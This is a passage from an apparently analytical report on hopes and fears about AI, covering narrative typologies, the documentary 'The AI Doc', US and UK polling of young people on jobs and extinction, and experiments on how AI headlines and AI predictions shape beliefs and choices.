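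| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Cave and Dihal see control as the link between each hope and its fear. Some of their material dates back to the eighth century BC. In *The automaton chronicles* (2018), they begin with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens with understanding, speech and strength to help him in his forge.

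The usual contest between doom and utopia doesn't follow the scheme's pairs. Amodei's long lives and cures belong under immortality, and freedom from necessary work belongs under ease. The extinction warning is closest to uprising, which is paired with dominance, the hope of using AI to gain power over other people. A debate between "AI will cure cancer" and "AI will kill us all" therefore takes a hope from one pair and a fear from another, and somebody could easily believe both. The job-loss forecast, however, is paired with ease. Machines do the work in both, but they differ in whether the people replaced still have an income and something worthwhile to do.

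Cave and Dihal's survey of 300 works can show that writers keep returning to the same pairs of hopes and fears, but it did not measure how many people share each one. Novels and films need conflict, so they probably contain more uprisings than people expect.

### The argument that there are more than two sides

In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024, first published in 2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas object to sorting people into two camps at all. They discuss a different split from doom and utopia, between an "Ethics" camp, which worries about harms such as bias and the mistreatment of workers, and an "Alignment" camp, which worries that people will lose control of a powerful AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. Some of the fiercest criticism came from researchers who also thought AI was dangerous but objected that the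 letter dwelt on speculative risks and neglected harms that companies were already causing.

Bristow and colleagues think the two camps disagree mainly over how likely an uncontrollable AI is, and that much of their quarrel about money and urgency follows from this. But both camps want stronger regulation and don't trust the companies to act responsibly. Many people belong to neither camp, including open-source developers, security specialists and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible. People who agree about extinction can also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, or whether anyone can still steer its development.

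Gilardi and colleagues, in a study that Anthis and colleagues summarise, also propose four narratives in AI news rather than two: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argued on KQED, a public broadcaster, that AI's boosters and doomers both believe in its enormous power, and that the important division is between them and people who question that power.

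The public still often gets the two-sided version, because a formal debate has one team for the motion and one against, and a headline has room for about one claim. Bristow and colleagues partly concede this, since they think both traditional and social media overstate the conflict. They also point out that dramatic talk of extinction brings media companies attention and revenue. Some questions do have two opposing answers. Anthis and colleagues, who also interviewed AI professionals, found that one of the main disputes was whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

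Both positions can be true. Most of the articles counted aren't about extinction or utopia, but the few that are may be the ones people remember and argue about. This is a guess, and the counts can't be used to test it.

### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached US cinemas on 27 March 2026. In it, Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his son will live in. In Toronto Life's *Model Citizen* (2026), he said people often present AI as something that will "either end the world or save it", and that an apocaloptimist "refuses the binary".

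The film nevertheless starts with the split between doom and utopia. As Mowshowitz describes it in *Movie Review*, people who fear extinction come first, Roher panics, and he then looks for reasons to be hopeful and finds technology optimists happy to supply them. Critics of present harms, including Bender, appear only after them and talk about deepfakes, inequality and the electricity and water that AI uses. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis appear later. Roher asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Yudkowsky says he won't, most of the optimists say there has never been a better time, and Amodei says people should do what they would have done anyway.

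In *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist*, Yung counts about 40 experts in three categories, yet the review's title names only two. The film also includes more than two views, but its main story follows one man from terror to hope. Someone whose main worry is biased hiring software doesn't fit easily into either part of that story.

On Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of the film's 57 reviews were positive. The *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* on RogerEbert.com praised it for starting a conversation without forcing a conclusion, while Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found more anxiety in it than technological rigour, and little that was new. Mowshowitz reports that a leading accelerationist and a member of Yudkowsky's institute both praised the film, and thinks it pleased both sides by giving each what it most wanted.

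In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that giving opposing views equal standing misleads viewers when the evidence favours one of them, and that Roher lets extreme predictions pass unchallenged. One of her examples is a claim by Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the race to build AGI, that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She replies that consumer protection, privacy and discrimination law already cover AI. That is true, but these laws apply to nearly every business, and Leahy was talking about rules for AI development itself.

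Mowshowitz also noticed how gently Roher treats his guests, but thinks this mainly exposes the weakness of the optimists, whose whole case seems to be that earlier technology turned out well. Neither critic is neutral, since Mowshowitz takes the danger of extinction very seriously and Weiss-Blatt writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. Their disagreement suggests that two people can watch the same "balanced" film and come away more convinced of what they already thought.

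The film ends by urging viewers to contact Congress and press for an international treaty. In Witte's model, a frightening message needs to offer an action like this, and viewers need to believe it would help. The film took about $1.3 million at the box office, or around 108,000 people at $12 a ticket, but ticket sales don't show how many of them contacted Congress.

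## What polls say young people hope and fear

In 2026, for the first time, most Americans under 30 told pollsters that AI worried them more than it excited them. Large majorities of young people also say they expect AI to take away some jobs. It's harder to tell how many expect AI to cause human extinction, because pollsters have published few answers from young people on that question and the results depend a good deal on its wording.

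### Growing concern among under-30s

Pew Research Center, a US organisation that recruits its respondents at random, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports answers from 3,488 US adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026, along with results from earlier years.

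| Year | Under 30, more concerned | Under 30, more excited | Aged 50 to 64, more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 25% | 41% |
| 2022 | 29% | 19% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 17% | 59% |
| 2024 | 39% | 19% | 56% |
| 2025 | 47% | 14% | 52% |
| 2026 | 55% | 11% | 47% |

Concern about AI jumped in every age group between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who were concerned rose 16 points among under-30s and fell nine points among those aged 50 to 64. It hardly changed among people aged 65 and over, and at 59% it is still slightly higher than among under-30s.

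Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole sample, and the margin for under-30s alone is wider, so the dip from 31% to 29% is too small to distinguish from chance. The rise since 2024 is much too large to be chance. Pew also worded the question differently in 2021, when it included a description of AI as programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. Measuring the rise from 2022 avoids that problem and makes it slightly bigger.

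The people in the young adult age group changed between 2021 and 2026, so its rise in worry does not show that the same people grew steadily more worried. Most of those aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young to take part in 2021, and those who were in their late twenties in 2021 have since moved into the next age group. Some of the rise may come from new adults who were already wary of AI at school.

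In a separate survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024 (Gallup, 2026). No other age group's views changed as much in the past year.

Young people in Pew's surveys have also become more pessimistic about jobs. The share of under-30s who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. They used to be less pessimistic than people aged 50 to 64 and are now level with them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks Gen Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties, as the most pessimistic generation about jobs. But expecting fewer jobs within 20 years is much milder than Amodei's forecast of up to 20% unemployment within five. Someone who expects a slow decline in office work could agree with Pew's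 statement and see no reason to change degree.

### Less excitement, more anger

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers Gen Z's feelings about AI in more detail. Between 24 February and 4 March 2026, 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 filled in a web survey for the study. Gallup recruits its adult panel at random and reached the 14- to 18-year-olds through parents on that panel. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI makes them curious, anxious, angry, excited or hopeful, so they could agree with several at once.

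Excitement fell from 36% to 22% in a year and hopefulness from 27% to 18%, while anger rose from 22% to 31%. Anxiety stayed steady at 42%. Curiosity, which Gallup had not asked about in 2025, was the most common feeling, at 49%.

Daily users are much more positive about AI than other young people, but their enthusiasm also fell by more percentage points. Their excitement fell by 18 points to 44%, and their hopefulness by 11 points to 38%. However, they started from a higher level and lost a smaller share of their earlier excitement, about 29% compared with about 39% for young people as a whole. The figures therefore don't show that heavy use puts people off AI.

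Anger didn't rise significantly among daily users, so most of the increase must have come from people who use AI less or not at all. Among those who never use it, 59% are angry, compared with 18% of daily users. Gallup can't tell whether using AI makes people calmer or whether angry people refuse to use it.

In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers. That fits another Gallup finding, that 48% of employed young people think AI's risks at work outweigh its benefits, up from 37% a year before. But his suggestion doesn't explain why daily users, many of whom must also be looking for work, are no angrier than they were.

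Young people also worry about AI's effects beyond jobs. In Gallup's survey, 42% expect AI to harm their critical thinking and 38% their creativity, in both cases more than expect it to help. McClain and Park report that under-30s largely think AI will make creativity and human connection harder to come by, and that they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it. Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents also think that AI designed to complete tasks faster will probably make learning harder. Gallup only asked whether they agreed with this negative statement, though, and many might also have agreed, if asked, that AI would make learning easier.

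### British students are more hopeful than the public

Students in Britain are noticeably more optimistic. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling firm Opinium surveyed four groups between 16 and 29 April 2026: 2,000 members of the public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers.

Among students, 43% agree that AI is positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. Men are more likely than women to agree in both groups, by 52% to 39% among students and 30% to 18% among the public. Male students are also more likely than female students to think AI will improve their own lives, by 57% to 40%. The overall figure for students therefore depends quite a lot on how many of those polled are men.

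Students were more likely than the public to believe both a gloomy and a hopeful forecast about jobs. Opinium asked how likely Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs was to come true within five years, without naming him, and 63% of students thought it likely, compared with 56% of the public. Opinium also asked about a World Economic Forum forecast that AI will remove around 90 million jobs worldwide and create nearly twice as many. Half of students thought that likely, compared with 25% of the public. At least 13% of students therefore thought both forecasts likely. The two views are consistent, because office jobs for new graduates could disappear while other jobs multiply.

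Students agree more with everything partly because they rarely answer "don't know". On the entry-level forecast, 7% of students had no view, compared with 21% of the public. Among those with a view, about 68% of students and 70% of the public believe the forecast, so students are no gloomier than the public. The gap remains on the promise of new jobs, at 54% of students against 35% of the public. British students seem to share the public's fear about office jobs but have more hope about what might replace them. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) also found more hope among students, with 56% of them and 28% of the public excited about new job opportunities from AI.

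Only 37% of employers think AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, compared with 55% of students and 57% of the public. Employers may be less worried because they know more about their own hiring plans or because they have less to lose.

These polls don't show that young Britons are optimistic and young Americans pessimistic, because Pew and Gallup surveyed young people in general, while students are a minority who have already committed to a degree. In King's sample of 16- to 29-year-olds, 22% expect AI to create as many jobs as it removes, closer to the public's 17% than to the students' 33%.

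### Hopes for shared gains, but little expectation of a scientific boom

Hope and fear about AI often occur together. In a May poll by YouGov and the *Economist*, young American adults were more likely than older ones to expect AI to produce economic gains that benefit everyone, but also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on (YouGov, 2026). The hopeful finding seems to conflict with *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026), which found in February that under-30s were the age group most sceptical about AI's future. But a young person could hold all of these views, for instance by expecting AI to make the country richer and life in it worse.

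The polls show less hope for cures. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adults of all ages, between 31 March and 2 April, to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, now and in ten years. For diagnosing illness, 22% thought AI was already better than people and 31% thought it would be in a decade. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. Few people in this poll seemed to expect the leap in scientific ability that Amodei's list of cures depends on. YouGov ran the poll seven months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some people may have changed their minds since.

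### Who believes in extinction

The most recent direct figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

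Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. They may also be avoiding the subject, as Witte's model predicts when people feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), described something like this. His main concern was losing his job, but he also brought up the *Terminator* film and said he could do nothing to control AI. It is also easy to say "likely" to a pollster, and some of the 27% may not believe it in any sense that would affect what they do.

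Jain's figure covers voters of all ages. An earlier YouGov poll found that under-30s were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity. Younger Americans were also more concerned about extinction in general, before YouGov mentioned any cause. Their fear of AI may therefore partly reflect a broader readiness to imagine the end of the world, perhaps because they expect to see more of the future.

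Other large polls cover related concerns but not extinction directly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. About 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Fortune adds that under-30s were more concerned than people of 60 and over. "Human control" could mean preventing a machine takeover or having a person check an automated loan decision, so even people who think extinction is nonsense can support it.

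Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP) surveys Americans aged 18 to 29 twice a year. Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) found that 59% of 2,040 respondents in November 2025 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. In the same poll, 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them, 14% expected it to create more, and 41% thought it would make work less meaningful. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,024 respondents in the autumn 2026 poll called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term finances.

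### How the question changes the ranking

Worries about jobs seem far more common than fear of extinction in these results, but the size of both depends on whether people rate each risk separately, choose from a list or answer in their own words. For its *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), Harvard IOP asked 2,018 young people in the spring which national issue concerned them most, and grouped their answers. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults in August 2025 to choose the likeliest causes of human extinction.

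| What people had to do | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the national issue that concerns them most (Harvard IOP) | Aged 18 to 29 | AI has no group of its own; jobs or unemployment, 1% |
| Choose their top two issues (Jain) | Voters | AI, 6% |
| Choose up to three likely causes of extinction (YouGov) | Adults | Nuclear war, 55%; climate change, 34%; a pandemic, 26% |
| Judge extinction from AI separately (Jain) | Voters | 27% call it likely |
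| Judge AI's threat to jobs separately (The Harvard Crimson) | Aged 18 to 29 | 64% call it serious |

When Harvard asked young people to name their main concern, 28% named an economic issue and 17% named war, while the United States was fighting Iran. Harvard listed concerns that only 1% had named, such as housing and crime, but did not list AI. Anyone who named AI was counted among the 11% who gave other answers. Six months later, nearly two-thirds of a similar sample called AI's effect on jobs a serious threat.

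Both results can be accurate. People who rate threats one at a time can call all of them serious, and many do. In the autumn Harvard poll, 68% also called the power of large corporations a serious threat. People who can name only one issue have to pick the most pressing, which in spring 2026 was often the price of food or the war. Separate ratings are better for finding out whether people accept that a danger exists. The issues they name unprompted are probably a better guide to what they will do, because people rarely make big changes in their lives over something they don't think of until a pollster mentions it.

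Asking about one cause of extinction can also create some of the concern. In YouGov's older poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but larger shares were concerned about several specific ways it might happen, including AI. That is odd, because anyone who fears extinction by AI should also fear extinction. YouGov attributes it to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than the general claim it illustrates. A machine uprising is easier to picture than "the end of the human race" because people have seen it in films. A pollster who asks only about AI will therefore tend to get a high figure.

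Even when people rate each risk separately, fewer are concerned about extinction than about more ordinary harms. In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end humanity, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy. People may think that losing their privacy is much more likely than extinction, or that it has already happened, so the survey doesn't show that they value privacy more than survival.

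Jobs probably rank first among young people's fears about AI, since the gap is wide and most of the polls agree on it. The order of the other fears is uncertain because no poll here asked the same young people about extinction, jobs, creativity and relationships in the same format. For example, the 73% who expected fewer jobs in Pew's poll and the 38% who expected harm to creativity in Gallup's came from different samples, and Gallup offered a middle answer that many chose.

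### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that in Pew's surveys, concern about AI was lower in many of 24 other countries than in the United States. Much of the public talk about AI is international, with the same company chiefs giving the same warnings and promises everywhere. If hearing them were enough to make people worry, levels of concern should differ less between countries. But countries also differ in how much of this talk local media repeat, how easily graduates find work and how far people trust their governments to regulate AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

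Young workers in Europe share the American fear about jobs. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) describes a European Commission survey in which workers who were younger, earned less or had less education were the most afraid that AI would displace them. AI is best at office work, which graduates tend to do, so we would expect graduates to be more afraid if people simply judged which jobs AI could do. People with little money or experience may instead be thinking about how hard it would be to find another job.

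### Booing at graduation ceremonies

At US graduation ceremonies in 2026, students booed speakers who praised AI. McClain and Park mention that young adults' scepticism about AI had made headlines in the months before their report. The booing was the most visible sign of that scepticism, and it fits the poll results. The graduates had started college around the time ChatGPT appeared, and many were about to look for their first full-time job.

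But a few dozen people can make a large hall sound hostile, and reporters had little reason to cover ceremonies where the audience clapped politely. It's also unclear why the students booed. They may have feared for their jobs, resented classmates who cheated with AI, or disliked a rich speaker telling them to be excited. They hadn't necessarily given up AI themselves, since McClain and Park report that most under-30s use chatbots. And the booing isn't evidence that anyone had chosen a different degree, because these students had just finished theirs.

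### Why the trend can't show that talk caused it

Young people became more worried about AI as warnings about it became more common, but the timing only partly supports the idea that the warnings caused the worry. Concern rose sharply at all ages between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that included the extinction statement but also the months when millions of people first tried a chatbot. Pew began its 2025 survey on 9 June, less than two weeks after Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs on 28 May, and under-30s were already eight points more concerned than in 2024. Unless the forecast had most of its effect in that time, something else caused much of the rise. Concern among under-30s rose another eight points by June 2026, after both the forecast and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so public talk about AI could have contributed more to that increase.

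Warnings alone don't easily explain why people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned, since they could read the same book and headlines. It may be that a forecast about entry-level jobs threatens a 22-year-old but not a 60-year-old, or that the two groups get their information from different places. In Harvard's spring poll, 34% of young people named social media, podcasts or YouTube as their main source of news, far more than named any newspaper or television channel. In either case, public talk could explain the difference, but so could a job market that had become worse only for people starting out.

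Few young people have lost a job to AI. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports a poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, in which 3% said they had lost a job to AI and 24% knew someone who had. Most of the fear must therefore come from something other than personal job loss, and public talk is an obvious candidate. However, the question misses people who apply for months and never get a first job, because they have no job to lose. In Harvard's spring poll, 70% of students at four-year colleges expected their class to have difficulty finding permanent work, but that question asked about the state of the economy and didn't mention AI.

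Young Americans were also growing more pessimistic about things that have little to do with AI. The share who expected to be better off than their parents fell from 30% in November 2025 to 25% in the autumn of 2026, when only 9% thought the country was heading in the right direction. In Gallup's study, the share of pupils whose school had rules about AI rose from 51% to 74% in a year, so AI became something teachers police for many teenagers. AI systems also improved a great deal, and a student who watched a chatbot finish an assignment in seconds could have worked out the threat to office jobs without hearing any forecasts.

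Anxiety about AI can also influence how the media cover it. Journalists write about AI anxiety because their readers are anxious, and Pew's finding became a news story within a day. Some of the public talk about AI reaches young people through their parents. In Gallup's study, 59% of school pupils had talked to their parents about AI. Of those, 83% had discussed how it might affect the world and 57% its importance for future careers. A national poll can't separate the effect of these conversations from the effect of what pupils saw online or noticed at school. To measure the effect of public talk alone, a researcher would have to give a warning or a promise about AI to some young people, chosen at random, and not to others.

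## Experiments that change what people read about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, came close to testing how public talk about AI affects young people's choices. They showed some people alarming headlines about AI and others hopeful ones, then compared their opinions with those of people who saw no headlines. But the 10,800 participants were American and British adults in general, and none of the 19 outcomes measured was about study or work. Economists have tested whether new information changes what students study, but most of the finished experiments used information unrelated to AI.

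### The claim that extinction talk distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi tested the *distraction claim*, which holds that talk of future extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Hanna and Bender argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that people should focus on AI's real harms, not hype about the end of humanity. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", and a *Washington Post* article that made similar complaints a week later. The UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

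The claim could be about individuals, who may only be able to worry about so much, or about institutions, since a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days. A survey experiment can only test the version about individuals.

### What five headlines did

Participants who saw headlines each got five, with a short lead text for each. Depending on the group, the headlines were about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

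The researchers ran the experiment three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In February they asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so from May they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

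The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Month | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | no |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | no |
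| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | no |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | no |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | no |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | just missed |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | no |

The correction for multiple testing matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect three or four to be statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

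Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of its length. The effect is small, but people read only five headlines. Worry about present harms mostly stayed level or rose slightly, except in May, when people who had read about extinction rated how much present harms would matter 0.42 points lower. The distraction claim predicts such a drop, but it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every type of outcome rather than one. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in May looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

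The increase in February suggests that one worry about AI can add to another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, interprets the result this way. It also objects to a social media post in which Hoes called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", and points out that a researcher who writes like that is hardly biased in favour of extinction warnings. However, the comparison group saw no headlines, so the increase might have occurred because any bad news about AI makes people feel worse about AI in general.

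People reasonably thought present harms much more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange, because AI killing everyone would obviously be worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps people rate anything serious near the top of a ten-point scale, or perhaps they did not take the catastrophe literally.

Hoes and Gilardi report regression results only for the extinction headlines, because their article is about distraction. Readers therefore learn little about the effects of the hopeful headlines, which were the experiment's closest equivalent to a promise of abundance.

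### Newsrooms, funders and lawmakers

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. She is right to qualify the claim, because a person can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a foundation can't give the same money to two projects.

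*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI systems as humanlike, accepts the experiment's result as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. It lists the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The counts of news articles are somewhat reassuring, since economic harms appeared more than three times as often as existential ones, but they can't show what editors would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

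Another version of the claim is that companies steer public discussion towards the distant future so that people don't ask about the present. Swoboda and colleagues reply that recent corporate communications show plenty of concern about immediate harms, because those are the harms that damage a brand.

Some campaigners for AI regulation make the more practical objection that extinction messages don't get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor intuition for exponential growth, and the story's lack of connection to their own lives. They argue that public concern rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, and tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. Their conclusion fits Witte's model, in which people look away from a threat they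 can't do anything about. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and its aim is to find messages that mobilise the public, so it is partly a guide to persuasion. Greater concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action.

### Texts that hardly moved the experts

Specialists have usually heard the arguments before, so reading them again might have less effect. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a randomly chosen passage and rated the statements again.

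In one of the four passages, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, explained the fear that AI might not do what people want. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warned about technology more broadly, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described a vivid near-future scenario. A *WIRED* article served as the baseline because it was about AI but did not discuss AGI or existential risk.

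The experts became very slightly more concerned, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The passages produced similar reactions. Some written comments were scathing, including one from a reader who found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field thinks this resistance shows that experts have settled worldviews, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. That may be true, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. About 1,090 people received the invitation, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to accept.

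Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of their scepticism. The reading experiment offers little support for this. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, an explanation from Russell should have reduced scepticism at least a little more than a magazine article, although people can learn little from five minutes of reading. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

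### Choosing after a machine has predicted the choice

Public talk about AI includes many predictions, and people may treat a predicted future as settled. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested a pure form of this idea on 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy.

Participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only Box B. They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

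In the first study, 41% of people gave up the certain dollar when an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided what went into Box B. In a larger repeat, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random device. Neither study involved a real prediction, because the researchers had fixed the AI's answer in advance.

One argument for giving up the dollar is that, if the AI predicts people well, those who leave Box A alone will mostly find $3 in Box B, and those who take both boxes will mostly find Box B empty. If p is the chance that the AI predicts correctly, leaving Box A pays 3p on average and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − p). This argument therefore favours leaving the dollar only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar had much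 the same opinion of it as those who didn't. Even by this argument, then, giving up the dollar made little sense for many who did so.

Naito and Shirado also tested hypothetical scenarios, including one about job hunting. A candidate has finished interviewing at a company that makes an offer only if AI predicts the candidate won't interview elsewhere. The company has already made its final decision, and the candidate must decide whether to turn down an interview at an equally attractive rival. Across this and two other scenarios, people made the self-denying choice (here, turning down the interview) 27% of the time when an AI had made the prediction and 11% of the time when there was no prediction. The effect isn't specific to AI, since the figure was 37% when a human expert had made the prediction.

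The effect also wore off slowly. When people played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, fewer gave up the dollar over time, but 31% still gave it up in the last round.

These experiments apply only partly to job-loss forecasts. The AI's predictions were about what each participant would do, while Amodei's forecast is about the labour market, and a student's choice to study accounting is no evidence of how many accountants firms will hire in 2030. Students may still show the same readiness to give up something certain because an authority seems to know the future, for example by dropping a subject they like because "AI will do all that anyway", though nobody in these studies was choosing a degree.

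### How an information experiment works

An *information experiment* tests how a piece of information, such as a forecast about AI, affects students by giving it to a randomly chosen group. The researcher first asks all the students what they believe and what they plan to study. One group then gets the information, the other gets something harmless of about the same length, and both answer the questions again. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large enough difference between their answers can be attributed to the information. Simply comparing students who had heard a forecast with students who hadn't would not show whether it changed enrolment, because students who follow news about AI probably differ from the rest in many other ways, including how much they already like computing.

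The better experiments then use college records to track the students, and many effects shrink at that stage. Before the information can change those records, a student has to believe it, apply it to their own case, change their plans, and register for different courses.

### Correcting students' beliefs about where a degree leads

Conlon and Patel (2023), in *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, measured several of these steps at Ohio State University. They began by observing that first-year students tend to picture one typical job for each subject. They define the typical job as the one whose share among the subject's graduates is highest relative to its share among everyone else. By this definition, doctor is the typical job for biology, even though most biology graduates do something else. In national surveys, 42% of students who planned to major in communications or journalism expected to become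 writers or journalists, while only 4% of graduates in those subjects do.

In 2021 Conlon and Patel showed half of their Ohio State students the jobs that graduates of the two subjects they were most likely to study go on to do. The other half answered questions about their classes. Students believed the figures but only partly applied them to themselves. For every ten percentage points by which they had overestimated the share of graduates in a subject's typical career, they lowered their estimate of their own chance of entering it by about three. The average student thought 43% of psychology graduates worked as counsellors, when 21% do, according to the published paper as quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist. Learning the true figure would lower such a student's estimate of their own chance by only about seven points.

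Their plans changed even less. Students who had been too optimistic about their favourite subject lowered their estimated chance of graduating in it by 3.6 percentage points, and by 7.5 points for subjects such as art or psychology, where the typical job is rare and the alternatives pay badly. Over the next two semesters, the too-optimistic students took 0.29 fewer classes in the subject and the too-pessimistic ones took 0.22 more. Neither change was statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups was only barely significant.

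The final version, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* put online in June 2026, is more encouraging. Conlon and Patel report significant effects on students' intentions and on the classes and majors they enrolled in. According to Conversable Economist, students who saw the figures stayed undecided for longer and were more likely to end up in a different subject from the one they had first favoured. A light correction can therefore change what students enrol in, although it had to reach first-year students before they had settled on a subject.

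In the 2023 draft, students who had been too pessimistic about their favourite subject still lowered their chance of graduating in it by 2.9 points after getting good news about it. Perhaps any statistics about careers make an undecided student think again. If so, a student who changes plans after reading about AI may simply be reacting to having to think about careers. Only an experiment whose comparison group also reads about careers can rule this out.

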